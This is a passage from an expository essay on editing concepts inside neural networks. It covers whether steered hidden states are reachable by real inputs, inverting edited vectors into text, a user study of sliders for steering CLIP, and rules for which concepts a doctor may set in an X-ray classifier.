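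The copying experiment also limits what follows from the theorem. Mishra and colleagues conclude that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt", but they prove this only for hidden states. Different hidden states can produce the same text, so a prompt might reproduce a steered model's output without reproducing its hidden states.

### Images can vary continuously

The counting argument doesn't carry over to images if we treat brightness as continuous. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a late layer might have 512. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the hidden numbers with respect to the pixels. A small pixel change u moves the state by about Ju. If the rows of J are linearly independent, then

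u = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹δ

moves the state by about δ, whatever small edit δ we choose. A slightly adjusted u produces the edit exactly, as long as the edit is small enough. Larger edits have no such guarantee, and some states remain impossible. For example, no image can give a negative value to a number that comes out of a ReLU.

This u is also the kind of pixel change an attacker would make. It shows that some array of pixels produces z', but not that any patient's X-ray does. Exact reachability therefore rules out almost every edit that adds a vector to a language model's hidden state, but allows every sufficiently small edit to an image classifier of this kind. To be useful for images, the criterion would have to require that a natural image produces z', and there is no complete list of natural images to check against.

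Language models can also take soft tokens, which are continuous vectors fed in where a word's vector would normally go. Mishra and colleagues exclude soft tokens from their theorem. They did try placing 1 to 15 of them before a prompt and adjusting them, but could not reproduce the steered answers. Soft tokens may make a match possible, but it could still be hard to find.

### Turning an edited state into text

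We can look for an input that comes close to matching an edited state and read it, instead of asking whether any input matches exactly. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2025) do this for short biographies in *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, which predates MANCE. They average an encoder's final-layer states to turn each biography into a vector, edit the vector to change the person's gender, and use an inverter to turn the result back into text.

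The inverter consists of two language models. The first generates an initial text from the vector. The second writes a better version using that text, the encoder's vector for it, and the difference between that vector and the target vector. It can repeat this step many times.

Avitan and colleagues compare three edits. LEACE erases gender, MiMiC gives the vectors of one gender the mean and covariance of the other, and MiMiC+ also pushes them further along the difference of means. Human raters read the texts before and after editing. With MiMiC, the share of women's biographies they took to be about a man rose from 3% to 82%, and the share of men's biographies they took to be about a woman rose from 10% to 86%.

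The texts also contained changes that nobody had asked for. A male lawyer in Florida became "Ms." and gained a family law practice. Doctors often lost the title "Dr." when they became women, and one "MD" became an "RN", a nursing qualification. When women became men, words such as "developer" and "managers" became more common. Changing gender had also changed profession, a correlated concept, and a validation probe for gender would not have detected this.

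Even without an edit, however, the inverter introduces errors, changing numbers and places and rephrasing sentences. A classifier trained on the original biographies predicted professions with 86.42% accuracy, but one trained on unedited reconstructions reached only 81.52%. To account for these errors, Avitan and colleagues compare word frequencies in the edited texts with those in unedited reconstructions. If "developer" appears 40 times after the edit and 10 times in the reconstructions, its score is log 4.

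This comparison removes the inverter's usual errors but may not remove those that edits cause. The inverter was trained only on vectors of real texts. If an edited vector is unlike any of these, the inverter may output stereotypes from its training data, in which case "family law" would come from the inverter rather than the edit.

The inverter can also hide that a state is unnatural, because it always produces text. Perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, was 22.62 under one model for the original biographies, 18.17 for the unedited reconstructions and between 18.29 and 19.14 for the edited texts. The inverter therefore makes even real biographies more predictable, so the fluency of an edited text is weak evidence about whether the edited vector is natural. The LEACE results show the same problem. Erasing gender from women's biographies should leave it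 undetermined, but raters judged 66% of the new texts to be about a man, 26% about a woman and only 8% unclear. English biographies normally use "he" or "she", so the inverter produced one or the other.

Readers also noticed some loss of quality. When MiMiC changed the subject's gender from female to male, readers found the original text more readable in 71 of 100 comparisons and the new text more readable in 21. For LEACE on women's biographies, the counts were 55 and 16, with 29 ties. Avitan and colleagues report no significant preference in that case, but their test counts ties against the original. When readers preferred one text, they chose the original in 77% of comparisons.

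A better check would be to encode the final text again and measure how far the resulting vector is from the edited one. The inverter already computes this difference at each correction step. If the distance were much larger for edited vectors than for real ones, the text would be a poor guide to the edit. For an edit inside a network, researchers could also compare the network's output for the new text with g(z'), its output from the edited state.

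### Knowing what to change

Someone who edits a concept also needs to know what value to give it. *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which eight machine-learning researchers and engineers tried to correct mistakes by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Seven had never used steering before. In the first task, words written on an image overrode its content, so CLIP could label a banana "zebra". In the second, replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job towards a lower-status one, such as nurse instead of doctor.

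A sparse autoencoder had split CLIP's hidden state into components. The participants saw which ones contributed most to the prediction, along with a description and example images for each. They first looked for the cause without changing anything, then received a slider for each component. If a is a component's activation, the slider sets it to

a' = a(1 + m)

with m between −1 and 1, so it can remove the component, double it, or do something in between.

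All eight participants corrected both mistakes, in an average of 2.1 attempts for the first task and 1.5 for the second. But only six had identified the responsible component in the first task, and one participant succeeded on the fourth attempt without recognising either the component or the problem. Another strengthened the components for bananas and cities until the labels became "Banana" and "Berlin". Only one participant understood how the slider worked. Others thought they were adjusting the network's weights or fine-tuning it.

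The participants could see the correct label on the screen, so they could succeed by moving sliders until the prediction matched it. The doctor has no such label when she needs the classifier's help. If she moves a slider until the network gives the diagnosis she expects, the result only reflects her own opinion. Labarta and colleagues also acknowledge that both faults were easy to see in the images, so the perfect success rate is weak evidence about harder cases.

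Several participants were cautious about their own corrections. Three worried that changing one component would affect others, and three pointed out that correcting one image doesn't show that the same edit works elsewhere. One suggested displaying a global score so users could weigh a local correction against its wider effects. Another said steering would be too uncertain for medical uses where lives are at stake.

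The slider also has a one-way restriction, because a component at zero stays at zero at every setting. The slider can remove a fracture that the network has wrongly registered, but it can't add one that the network has missed completely. This restriction comes only from the formula, whereas Ustun and colleagues restrict features because of what people can do.

### Which concepts may a user set?

A better restriction would depend on what the user can know. Ustun and colleagues sort features by how a person can change them. For concept edits, we could sort concepts by the evidence that a user has for their values. A list for the doctor might begin like this:

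| Concept | Changes she may make | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture | To "present" if she sees one; to "absent" only after a further scan | A single view can hide a fracture |
| Pacemaker | Either way | The patient's records settle the question |
| Frontal or side view | None by hand | The image file should supply the value |
| No finding | None | This is the output that the network has to predict |
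| A component without a reliable name | None | She can't know what its value should be |

The fracture is like the PhD in that a change in one direction needs stronger evidence than a change in the other. The list of editable concepts also depends on the network. A concept should be on the list only if the probe predicts it accurately and correct edits to it improve predictions on held-out cases. A researcher testing the network could use a longer list, since she may want to set concepts to values she knows are false.

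The causal rules for loan applicants don't carry over directly, because the doctor's correction is evidence about a patient, not a treatment. An action changes only its effects, whereas evidence also changes how likely the possible causes are. For example, when she confirms a fracture, swelling (an effect) becomes more likely, and so do brittle bones (a possible cause). The list should therefore state which other concepts may change along with the one she sets.

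With a fixed list, researchers could also prove that no permitted edit changes the output, as Ustun and colleagues do for loans. The X-ray networks of Laguna and colleagues have 13 yes-or-no concepts, so a computer can try all 8,192 combinations. If no permitted combination changes the prediction, the doctor knows that no correction she is competent to make will change it. If some do, she shouldn't see which ones until she has entered her own findings. Otherwise she could choose a correction because of the diagnosis it produces, as the participants could with their sliders.
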